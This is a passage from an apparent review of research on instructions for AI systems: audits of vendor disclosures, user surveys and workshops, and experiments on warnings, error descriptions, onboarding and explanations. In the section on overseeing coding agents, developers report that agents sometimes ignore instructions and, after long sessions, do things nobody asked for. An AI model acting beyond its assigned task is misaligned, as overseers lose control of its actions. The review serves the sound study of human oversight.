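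Some auditors are less careful about what they infer from missing information. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, which scored the websites of companies that sell AI to vets, treats missing information as "evidence of absence". If a website leaves out information, outsiders can't check the product, but the omission is only weak evidence that the vet who bought the product has no instructions.

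The objection is weaker for consumer agents, because someone who signs up for a browser agent usually gets little beyond the public help pages and the product's screens. Business platforms may give paying customers more.

The best evidence on the objection comes from Japan, where the law requires package inserts for medical devices and the inserts are public. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that the national regulator had approved by the end of 2024. These are real instructions, and they reported overall accuracy much more often than the American summaries did. Eighteen of the 20 gave a sensitivity, compared with 24% of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read. The comparison is rough because the American sample included many other kinds of device, but the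 difference is large.

Some of these figures would be useful to an operator. One breast ultrasound tool had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 2.2%, so it marked something in nearly every healthy patient. A doctor who knew only the first figure would trust its alarms far too much. Another insert, for software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, listed 1.3 false alarms per patient on Canon scanners and 2.9 on Siemens scanners. A radiologist who had read this and moved from a Canon scanner to a Siemens one could expect more than twice as many false alarms and not suspect a fault.

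But the inserts were no better at reporting differences between patients. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Sixteen of the 20 gave the number of cases in the test but no breakdown of who the patients were. Only three gave separate results for different makes of scanner.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also had text from the vendors themselves, and only 21% of those statements specified the patients. So the objection probably explains many of the missing accuracy figures, but it is a weak explanation for the missing information about patients, which customers don't seem to receive reliably either.

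Asking developers directly might fill some gaps. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* did this for three medical tools, but scored both "unknown" and "not able to disclose" as zero. Both answers leave an operator equally uninformed, but a hospital can negotiate for information the developer is withholding, while finding out what the developer doesn't know requires a new test.

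In the Japanese study, Kikuchi and colleagues scored the clinical evidence in the inserts but did not assess their warnings or directions for use. None of the other audits reports how often a document gives operators both a sign to watch for and an action to take. Researchers could find out by collecting manuals from hospitals, which already have them, and checking each warning for both.

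## Surveys, workshops and interviews with the people who use instructions

Auditors can identify what a document leaves out, but not whether its readers would have looked for the missing item or known where to look. To learn that, researchers have to ask the people who use AI systems.

### Can people find what they need?

Spagnolli and colleagues tested whether the list in Article 13 of the AI Act works as a table of contents. They condensed it into 12 section titles, such as "Intended purpose of the AI system" and "Human control over the machine". They also prepared 24 questions about a medical AI device, adapted from a review of 105 earlier studies. Each of the 812 participants read the titles, received two questions at random and chose the section they thought most likely to contain each answer. Participants also rated their confidence and the relevance of the information from 1 to 5.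 Between 63 and 70 people answered each question.

| Question | Share who chose the most popular section |
|---|---|
| Does a person oversee the device? | 71% |
| Does it come with simple explanations of its results? | 63% |
| Which types of patient are under-represented in its tests? | 57% |
| Is training available? | 46% |
| Are there patients for whom it is not recommended? | 44% |
| What does it take into account about each medical situation? | 19% |
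| Does it connect to the health system in my region? | 18% |

If everyone had guessed, each section would have attracted about 8% of the answers, so the titles gave some help with every question. But for 14 of the 24 questions, no section attracted half the answers. (The paper's text puts the number at 16 but lists only 14.)

Some of the disagreement is unsurprising. Article 13 doesn't require a provider to state whether insurance covers a treatment or whether the device shows advertisements, so participants had no obviously right section to choose. The disagreement over information about unsuitable patients is more worrying, because a doctor needs it before using the device. That information could reasonably go under the intended purpose, the risks, the performance for particular groups or proper usage.

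Participants were more confident about the questions they agreed on, which suggests they partly knew when they were guessing. Unsure readers may try a second section or ask a colleague, but Spagnolli and colleagues warn that some will give up.

These percentages measure agreement, not success in finding an answer, because there was no document behind the titles for people to check. With a real electronic manual, a doctor could search for "children" and ignore the headings. The survey also didn't test whether anyone understood a section's content. A radiologist could find the right page about SmartChest's labels and still misread them. The titles themselves caused some trouble, as 203 people marked the word "resilience" as obscure.

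Narayanan's thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), examined how easily people could find information in eight real tools that build predictive models automatically, which a personnel department could use to screen CVs. Narayanan went through them as a non-expert might, looking for ways to detect and correct bias. Few of the tools had visible alerts or explanations, and most left the user to find the problem. Because this was an expert imagining a beginner's experience, the walkthrough could identify obstacles but not how many real recruiters would get stuck on them.

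### Different readers, different priorities

The groups in the survey also disagreed about topics other than training and under-represented patients. Whether the device connects to the regional health system ranked fourth among health professionals and nineteenth among patients. The regulations a device must follow ranked ninth among managers and twenty-third among health professionals.

Managers' and health professionals' rankings had a correlation of 0.40, the lowest between any two groups, compared with 0.75 for managers and IT workers. This difference could matter a lot in a hospital, where a manager often chooses the product and a clinician has to use it. A manager who judged the instructions by their own priorities might not notice missing information about training, which managers ranked twenty-first.

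The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the small number of ratings adds noise, which lowers a correlation even when two groups want the same things. Spagnolli and colleagues recruited everyone through an online panel and did not look for managers or IT workers employed by hospitals. The patients were 26 years old on average, much younger than most people with a chronic illness.

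The recommendations are sensible even if the exact rankings are wrong. Spagnolli and colleagues advise providers to keep one set of documents with a different entry point for each kind of reader, test drafts with users, and leave marked spaces for information that depends on the site. For the invented X-ray tool, the provider could print the tool's sensitivity and leave a space for the share of its flags that are correct at each site.

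### Workshops that drafted instructions

Gils and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions for several AI systems, including health devices. According to Spagnolli and colleagues, these documents were prepared and tested with groups of 21 and 15 stakeholders. Gils and colleagues advise providers to use a logical structure with a table of contents, and to refer readers to technical manuals for more detail. Judging by the survey, a table of contents won't help much if it only repeats the Act's headings. The heading "Patients for whom you should not use this device" would probably be easier to find than "Performance with specific (groups of) persons".

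Ooms and colleagues (2025) ran a similar workshop on human oversight. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how companies, civil society groups and technical experts mapped the uses and technical properties of systems, then drafted compliance documents to see whether the legal requirements worked in practice. It also questions whether regulators can learn enough from such workshops, because each one has to be specially organised. A provider has an easier task, because it only has to test its own instructions and already knows who its customers are.

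Companies have asked for some freedom in how much they explain. Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, collected comments on the draft AI Act in June and July 2022 from 62 participants at more than 50 companies. Meta's *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023) reports that businesses thought the right level of detail varied greatly with the audience. AI companies have an interest in flexible rules, but the survey of users supports the same conclusion.

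One way to serve several audiences is to show them the product. Punzi and colleagues suggest sample screenshots and walkthroughs based on the deployer's typical uses. For the nursing software, a walkthrough could show a recruiter what to do with two nearly identical scores.

### What clinicians want to know before they start

A clinician new to an AI tool has different questions from one who wants a single result explained. *Hello AI* (2019) is based on interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations in advance, as well as the reasons for individual predictions. They also wanted to know its point of view and what its developers had designed it to optimise, much as they would get to know a colleague before asking for a second opinion.

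The request about design goals is the most useful one for people who write instructions, because Article 13 has no separate item for it. If developers tuned a system to miss as few cancers as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result, one sentence explaining that trade-off could stop a pathologist from dismissing the system as unreliable.

Later interviews mostly confirm these requests and add a few more. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, showed introductory materials for an AI tool to 12 health professionals and four students. Besides the usual performance figures, participants wanted benchmarks for comparison, the practical benefits of the tool and a chance to try it out. A trial is a good idea. A provider could include ten practice cases on which the tool makes typical mistakes, so that users see its weaknesses before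 using it with patients. Easy cases alone would teach users to trust the tool too much.

It is less clear who should provide this introduction. In *Bridging perspectives*, AI experts and health professionals both stressed that users need to know the scope within which they may use a tool, though the experts thought users didn't need to understand the underlying model's logic. But one health professional had found AI experts unable to teach what their systems do and don't do. Another described a project on MRI images in which the hospital had to handle testing and implementation without support from the company. These individual experiences don't show how common the problem is, but they give hospitals a reason to settle who will train their staff before signing a contract.

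### Overseers who did the AI's job again

People also need to know what their own job is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with a total of 12 computer scientists and psychologists, all with grading experience. Participants received a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had awarded to 82 answers to test questions. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

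Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they couldn't do this properly, and they later called the approach inefficient. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits". Others felt frustrated, bored or useless.

Faas and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the role, but the participants had a reasonable excuse, because nobody had told them how often the AI was wrong or on which answers. Without that information, an overseer can't tell which answers are safe to skip. One participant similarly said that it would have been easier to focus on oversight with more information about the system.

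Participants came up with different ideas for a better approach. Some would check answers with zero or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse on extreme cases. Others would look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed by a small margin. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. An examiner's choice could decide whether a particular student passes, so a university shouldn't leave it to personal taste. The instructions should state which answers to check first, how many of the rest to sample and when to stop checking.

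Participants then designed screens on paper that would make the role clearer. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it would lead people to grade everything again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Several participants wanted the AI to show its confidence, so that they could begin with the answers it was least sure about. That would help only if the system tended to be less confident when it was wrong. A wrong grade given with high confidence would go to the bottom of the list, where a tired examiner might never reach it.

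The workshops did not establish which approach catches the most errors. The participants were also overseeing an AI for the first time, and someone who did it every week might stop re-grading even if they had no instructions.

### Developers who set limits first

Software developers have more practice with this kind of work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write software. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent worked, and found four kinds of oversight.

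| When | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Before giving the agent a task | Listed things the agent must never delete, ruled out certain code libraries and wrote standing instructions about the project |
| While planning the task | Drafted a plan with the agent, divided the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the hardest part of the code themselves |
| While the agent worked | Very little; a few glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long |
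| After it finished | Read the changed code, ran tests or asked for a summary or diagram |

The first two kinds matter most for instructions, because most descriptions of oversight begin once there is an output to check. Developers put effort into the early stages partly to save work later. A person can read and test an agent's change to one small function, but a change across forty files may be too much for anyone to review carefully.

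Not everyone did this preparation. One developer used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings. Another worked with an agent that a different team had set up, and didn't know who had chosen the model. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore recommend configuration guides that explain how to control particular kinds of behaviour, and want products to show their limits and default settings early.

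The instructions that come with an agent should therefore include a section to read before the first task. It should list what the agent can do under the default settings, such as deleting files or sending data to another company. It should also distinguish settings that block an action from written requests that the agent might not follow. One developer said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. A user who writes "never delete customer records" in a project file needs to know whether the software enforces that rule. If another team controls the settings, that team needs this section at least as much as the developer does.

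The interviews also suggest possible triggers for intervention. One developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began to do things nobody had asked for. Another found that correcting an agent halfway through a task didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A provider could test both observations and turn them into advice on when to start a new session. It shouldn't just copy the times, because they come from one person's experience with the agents of mid-2025.

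Developers took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, although a test can't reveal a fault it wasn't written to detect. One developer usually just trusted the model when working with an unfamiliar library. Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident if they agreed, although agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

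Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. That is fair for a prototype, where one participant was happy to let the agent "run wild", but less convincing for software that other people depend on. Another participant read and approved every line of such code. Instructions will be more realistic if they allow for shortcuts and explain when each one fails. A busy developer would find "Passing tests do not show that the code is secure" more useful than "review all output carefully".

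Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All had experience with agents, and most had programmed for many years, so beginners would probably do worse at oversight. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they watched so little of the work. Someone whose agent runs for a whole day can't rely as much on a quick review at the end.

### What people's own accounts can establish

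None of these studies measured how many operators read their instructions. Spagnolli and colleagues paid each participant £3, made them wait before they could continue and excluded anyone who couldn't say what instructions for use were. Operators have no such incentives on an ordinary working day. The case of the developer who had barely looked at the settings is concerning, but it doesn't show how common this is. Providers with online manuals could count how many customers open each page, which would be better evidence than asking people whether they had read it, though some customers may open a page by mistake.

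Self-report is good for discovering problems that a provider hasn't thought of. A small sample is enough to show that "resilience" is a confusing word, that an "accept" button encourages examiners to grade every test again, or that a developer may not know who configured the agent. The provider can fix each of these with little effort, so little is lost if the problem turns out to be rare.

The survey is much less useful for deciding what to leave out. Participants rated all 24 kinds of information as relevant, including whether the device shows advertisements. They could ask for more information without having to read it, but at work every extra page takes time and makes the others harder to find. It would be fairer to have people choose, for example by naming the five facts they would want on a single sheet.

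People also can't reliably report whether information would change what they do. The grader who fell back into old habits already knew what the task was, so repeating it in a manual might have made no difference. Clinicians and graders both asked for the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and this information may well help them. To find out, researchers have to give it to only some people and compare how many of the AI's errors each group catches.

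## Experiments on explaining outputs and known errors

Researchers test whether information about an AI's errors helps people catch them by giving the information to some people and withholding it from others. They need to measure both how often people correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they follow it when it is right, because someone who rejected every output would never accept an error but would get no benefit from the AI.

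### General warnings

The vaguest information is a notice that the AI can be wrong. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such a notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read feedback under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the notice changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and students who didn't changed 15.3%.

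The title claims more than the trial can show. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to catch. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The estimate is also imprecise. It is compatible with a warning more than halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

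In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 participants answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Some of the advice was right and some contained real errors. One group saw plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a disclaimer, highlighted the words the model was least certain about, or left the final answer implicit so that people had to work it out.

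These changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all the advice, good and bad. Only the disclaimer made people better at judging when to rely on the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. There were just two LSAT questions, so this result may depend on those particular questions. Highlighting had the least effect. Leaving the answer implicit helped people trust their own judgement, but they took much longer to answer.

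In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) compared 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. But only three of the studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. One was the trial with ambiguous diagnoses. In another, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before. The third was the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which the disclaimer did better than two more elaborate measures. A provider should therefore not rely on a general warning alone, but the evidence is too limited to conclude that such warnings are useless.

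### Descriptions of where the AI fails

Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can increase people's trust in it. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted. A radiologist who learns that X-ray software can mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a lung may keep trusting it despite its false alarms, without becoming better at noticing what it misses.

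For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with descriptions of where the AI fails and how often, but not why.

The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one difficult group and one of five in another. When an item from a difficult group appeared, people in the third condition also saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

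On two of the three tasks, people who had both the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. But a provider writing instructions needs to know whether descriptions help people who already have the AI. Among people who had the AI, overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task between those who had the descriptions and those who did not.

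The descriptions clearly helped people correct errors in only one of the six difficult groups, two similar kinds of woodpecker. People working alone could tell these birds apart fairly well, and people who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse. Adding the description restored accuracy, so it mainly undid harm the AI had caused.

Cabrera and colleagues attribute more of the overall gain to the ordinary items, on which people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more often. They suggest that the AI looked more reliable once people could see that its errors were confined to certain groups. The soldier experiments had a similar result, except that here the AI deserved the extra trust. However, the two groups that had the AI did not differ significantly on the ordinary items either, so this explanation needs another test.

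The review task shows how people can fail to use a good description. Each review was either fake or real, so when the AI was right only 20% of the time on a type of review, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time, and people should have chosen it. Following the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversing its answers on the other ten would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for always following it. Participants did not improve significantly on either difficult group. They might have done better if told to "choose the opposite answer".

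The satellite images caused the reverse problem. People working alone were already about 90% accurate on them, so they could see the AI's errors without any description.

Blanchard and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance across all three domains. The experiment is promising, but its clearest evidence that descriptions help people correct an AI comes from five woodpecker pictures per person. Participants also did not have to remember the descriptions, because each one appeared beside the item it applied to. A printed manual cannot display descriptions this way, although software could if it recognised the difficult cases itself.

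### Lessons before use

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a real AI and taught people about its weaknesses beforehand. The AI was Faster R-CNN, an image recognition model from 2015. Participants had to decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light.

An algorithm looked for groups of photographs on which people tended to wrongly rely on the AI or wrongly ignore it. A language model then described each group in words. In each lesson, the participant judged one photograph from a group and found out whether they and the AI were right. The participant then read the group's description, saw more examples and learned whether to use or ignore the AI for such photographs. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

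| Condition | Accuracy on road photographs |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, practice and feedback only | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, full lessons | 82.6% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with no lessons, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Each condition had about 50 people. Practice and feedback without descriptions led to accuracy between these two levels, but not clearly different from either. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain came from knowing the AI's weaknesses and how much from practice.

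Everyone who used the AI, including the group without lessons, had first read a card about it. Like a short set of instructions, the card described the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for several kinds of photograph. People who had read the card but had no lessons were no more accurate with the AI than people working without it. The card was clearly not enough by itself, but it may have prevented a worse result, which the experiment could not test because no group used the AI without the card.

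Participants also couldn't use part of the card. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for those with none, but they couldn't know which figure applied because they were trying to find out whether there was a traffic light. Writers of instructions can easily make this mistake. Some X-ray software is less accurate for small lung collapses, but a radiologist looking at an unflagged scan doesn't yet know whether it shows one. She could use a warning that accuracy is lower for patients who were lying down, because she can find that out before she reads the scan.

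Mozannar and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiple-choice knowledge questions and GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. This time the lessons made no difference. People working with the AI answered 74.4% of questions correctly after the lessons and 75.0% without them. The AI alone scored 72.9% and people alone 52.8%. The researchers suggest that this gap left people little to contribute. They also note that the AI's answers came with explanations, some of which expressed uncertainty, so people already had some warning.

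Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons for this failure. One possibility was that the model's errors followed no pattern. To check, they grouped questions by subject and measured each group's share of all errors (its coverage) and its number of wrong answers for every right one (its error ratio). They considered a subject worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. They did find patterns to teach, as every mathematics subject they examined met this standard, and so did two health subjects that together contained 37% of the errors on health questions.

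The method that Mozannar and colleagues used to find patterns did not recover these well. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking it to describe them worked better, though results varied. The original lessons may therefore have taught people the wrong things.

Stringham and colleagues found no benefit from teaching in team accuracy. They then measured how well participants could predict when the model would fail, and taught participants did better. This suggests that people can learn an AI's weaknesses and still lack the knowledge to answer the questions it gets wrong. Predicting a failure is still useful to an operator who can pass the case to somebody who knows more, but a test in which everyone must answer alone won't measure this benefit.

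### Seeing the aid fail

People can also learn about an aid's errors by experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who managed faults in a simulated process control system. An aid diagnosed each fault and recommended a repair. One group only learned that the aid could fail, while the other also saw it fail during training. The second group later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, though not all of it. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked the least. The sample was too small to show how many wrong repairs the training would prevent.

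In other experiments, seeing failures has mostly made people use an AI less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

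Bids fell with the success rates people had seen, but by much too little. If people had expected those same success rates when using the tool themselves, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents instead of 6. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted their skill, but that should have lowered all three bids. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams and those who had seen it fail on complex ones. The experiment measured whether people chose to use the tool, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed its errors.

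General education about AI does not seem to protect people fully from its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in GPT-4o's suggestions, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

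Practice cases that show a tool's typical mistakes give people both exposure and specific information. The lessons about road photographs did this, which may partly explain why they worked.

### Help at the moment of use

All of this information describes how an AI behaves in general. A provider can also give people information about the specific output they are looking at, such as the evidence for it, the AI's confidence in it or an explanation of it.

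In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several combinations of these at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which this AI was least confident, because people judged those more accurately than it did. Each version of the AI's help went to a different group of about 72 people.

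| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

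Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People who saw them did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. This is further evidence that a general warning does little against a persuasive wrong answer.

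The result for evidence alone is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the researchers tested nine forms of help and one success at this level could occur by chance. When they repeated the test with people from the same pool who had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as people become more skilled. That is plausible, because unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, but chance may also explain part of the difference between the two tests.

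Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues that also supports the distinction between evidence and explanation. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers whether or not the answers were correct, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without giving people a source they can check.

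But explanations sometimes help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong, and randomly assigned 20 students to each kind of support.

| Support | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
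|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's own explanations improved both kinds of decision and raised students' scores above the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. Students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The probabilities did not help, probably because the model was often almost certain of wrong answers. A provider should therefore test whether confidence is lower for incorrect outputs before telling operators to use it as a guide.

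Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which students worked out the missing shape in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. The explanation then left their accuracy about the same but made them more confident. In another experiment, with 100 students, those who received explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, corrected 16.2% of its errors. Students who saw probabilities from a different AI corrected 37.5%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

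The two kinds of task used different models, so the contrast may partly reflect the quality of the explanations. Another possible reason, more useful to people who write instructions, is that an LSAT argument can be checked using only what is on the page, so a careful reader can see a flawed step in the AI's reasoning. Checking a factual claim would require looking elsewhere, and checking the answer to a shape puzzle would require translating the words back into a picture. If this is right, a written explanation of why software flagged an X-ray would help a radiologist less than a mark on the suspicious area, which she can compare with the image.

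Showing alternatives is another way to discourage people from accepting an answer without question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5-mini gave people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions about which the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People had mainly learned to accept good answers, which is useful but is not the same as supervising the AI.

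### Why specific information can help

The worked example's rule for when to check an output helps explain these results. It weighs the chance that the output is wrong (*p*), the chance that a check finds the error (*d*) and the loss from a missed error against the cost of checking (*c*).

A general warning can raise a person's estimate of *p* for every output alike. People may then check more or trust less, but they still don't know which outputs are more likely to be wrong. A description of where the AI fails raises the estimate for some outputs and lowers it for the rest, so people can check the first group and save time on the others. Neither kind of information makes people better at finding an error when they check. Evidence can, which increases *d*, and it can also make checking quicker, which reduces *c*.

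This account fits most of the failures. On the knowledge questions, people were far less accurate than the AI, so knowing its weak subjects did little to help them correct it. In the study that measured predictions separately, people became better at predicting the AI's errors but no more accurate. On the satellite images, people could already find the errors without help. The woodpecker task was the favourable case, because people could tell the birds apart but had stopped doing so when an AI offered an answer. Practised fact-checkers may have gained nothing from the AI's evidence because they had become good at finding evidence themselves.

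Other results fit less well with the idea that specific, timely information helps most. Mozannar and colleagues also displayed a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each output that belonged to a known group. This was the most specific information in their experiment, and it came exactly when people needed it, but there is no sign that it improved scores. On road photographs, people who had taken the lessons and also saw recommendations scored 79.9%, compared with 82.6% for lessons alone. They accepted the AI's answer with a single click on 66.5% of the photographs, compared with 25.5% for lessons alone. On knowledge questions, people who saw recommendations without lessons scored 69.8%, compared with 75.0% for people who had neither. Neither difference in scores is statistically conclusive. People may have treated the recommendation as more automated advice to follow, although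 it could also be wrong.

The disclaimer that helped on two LSAT questions also doesn't fit the account well, since it didn't indicate which advice was bad. It may have worked by prompting people to reread arguments they could check. If so, it would be a useful reminder only for tasks in which a second look is likely to reveal the error.

Specific information therefore seems to help only if two further conditions are met. People must be able to recognise the situation it describes before they know the answer, and they must be able to do better than accept the output. The instruction to read every scan of a patient who was lying down meets both, because the patient's position is known and a radiologist can find many of the abnormalities that the software misses. An instruction to "be careful with small lung collapses" meets neither very well. No experiment discussed here compared such instructions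 directly, and nearly all of them tested people soon after giving them the information, whereas a radiologist may read the manual months before she needs it.

### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used AI that was already old by the end of 2026. The newest general-purpose models tested, ChatGPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, date from 2025. The best evidence on failure descriptions comes from a mock-up, and the best evidence on lessons comes from an image model released in 2015. Nobody seems to have repeated either kind of experiment with a leading model from 2026.

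A model's age probably matters less for the findings about people, since a radiologist can misunderstand a percentage or trust a fluent explanation whichever model produced it. It matters more for the size of any benefit, because people can correct only the errors they can recognise. When Xu and colleagues compared people and GPT-5-mini on questions from eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and the detection of deception, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. That share may be even smaller for stronger models on similar questions, but it could be larger on work where people have information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's history.

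The errors of better models may also be harder to describe. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5-turbo failed at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one such skill, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. GPT-4o's list of weaknesses would be easier to remember, but it would warn people about a much smaller share of the model's mistakes. A user who still relied on the list for GPT-3.5-turbo would distrust GPT-4o on skills where it now fails less often.

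## Experiments on explaining autonomy and when to take over

A driver supervising a car that steers itself has to decide from second to second whether to take over, often with no signal that anything is wrong, whereas people in the experiments on outputs could study one answer at a time. Most experiments on this decision involve cars, but a few recent ones involve software agents.

### Reading about a car's limits

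In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kind of information in an owner's manual prepares people to decide when to take over from a car. In a driving simulator, 28 people watched videos of a partially automated car in city traffic. One group had received information about the system's functions and limits, and the other had received none. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they felt the car could no longer cope and they would take back control. The researchers had used the system description to decide in advance which videos required taking over. Overall, the information did not seem to help people make the right decision.

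One likely reason is that a manual describes limits in general terms, while a driver has to recognise them in a particular street. A driver who has read that "the cameras may not work in heavy fog" still has to judge how heavy the fog is. In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (2020), Boelhouwer and colleagues later mentioned that a good score on a knowledge test had not predicted how people used the automation. So at least some people knew the limits but didn't apply that knowledge.

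The experiment is only weak evidence that manuals are useless, because it was small enough to have missed a modest benefit. The participants also pressed a button while watching a video instead of driving, so they could not feel the car brake late or drift in its lane, and a wrong decision had no consequences.

Another simulator experiment had a better result for manuals, but it measured a different outcome, how well people switched between automation modes. In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) gave drivers basic information, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial. The researchers rated how well they switched between the car's Level 2 and Level 3 modes, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

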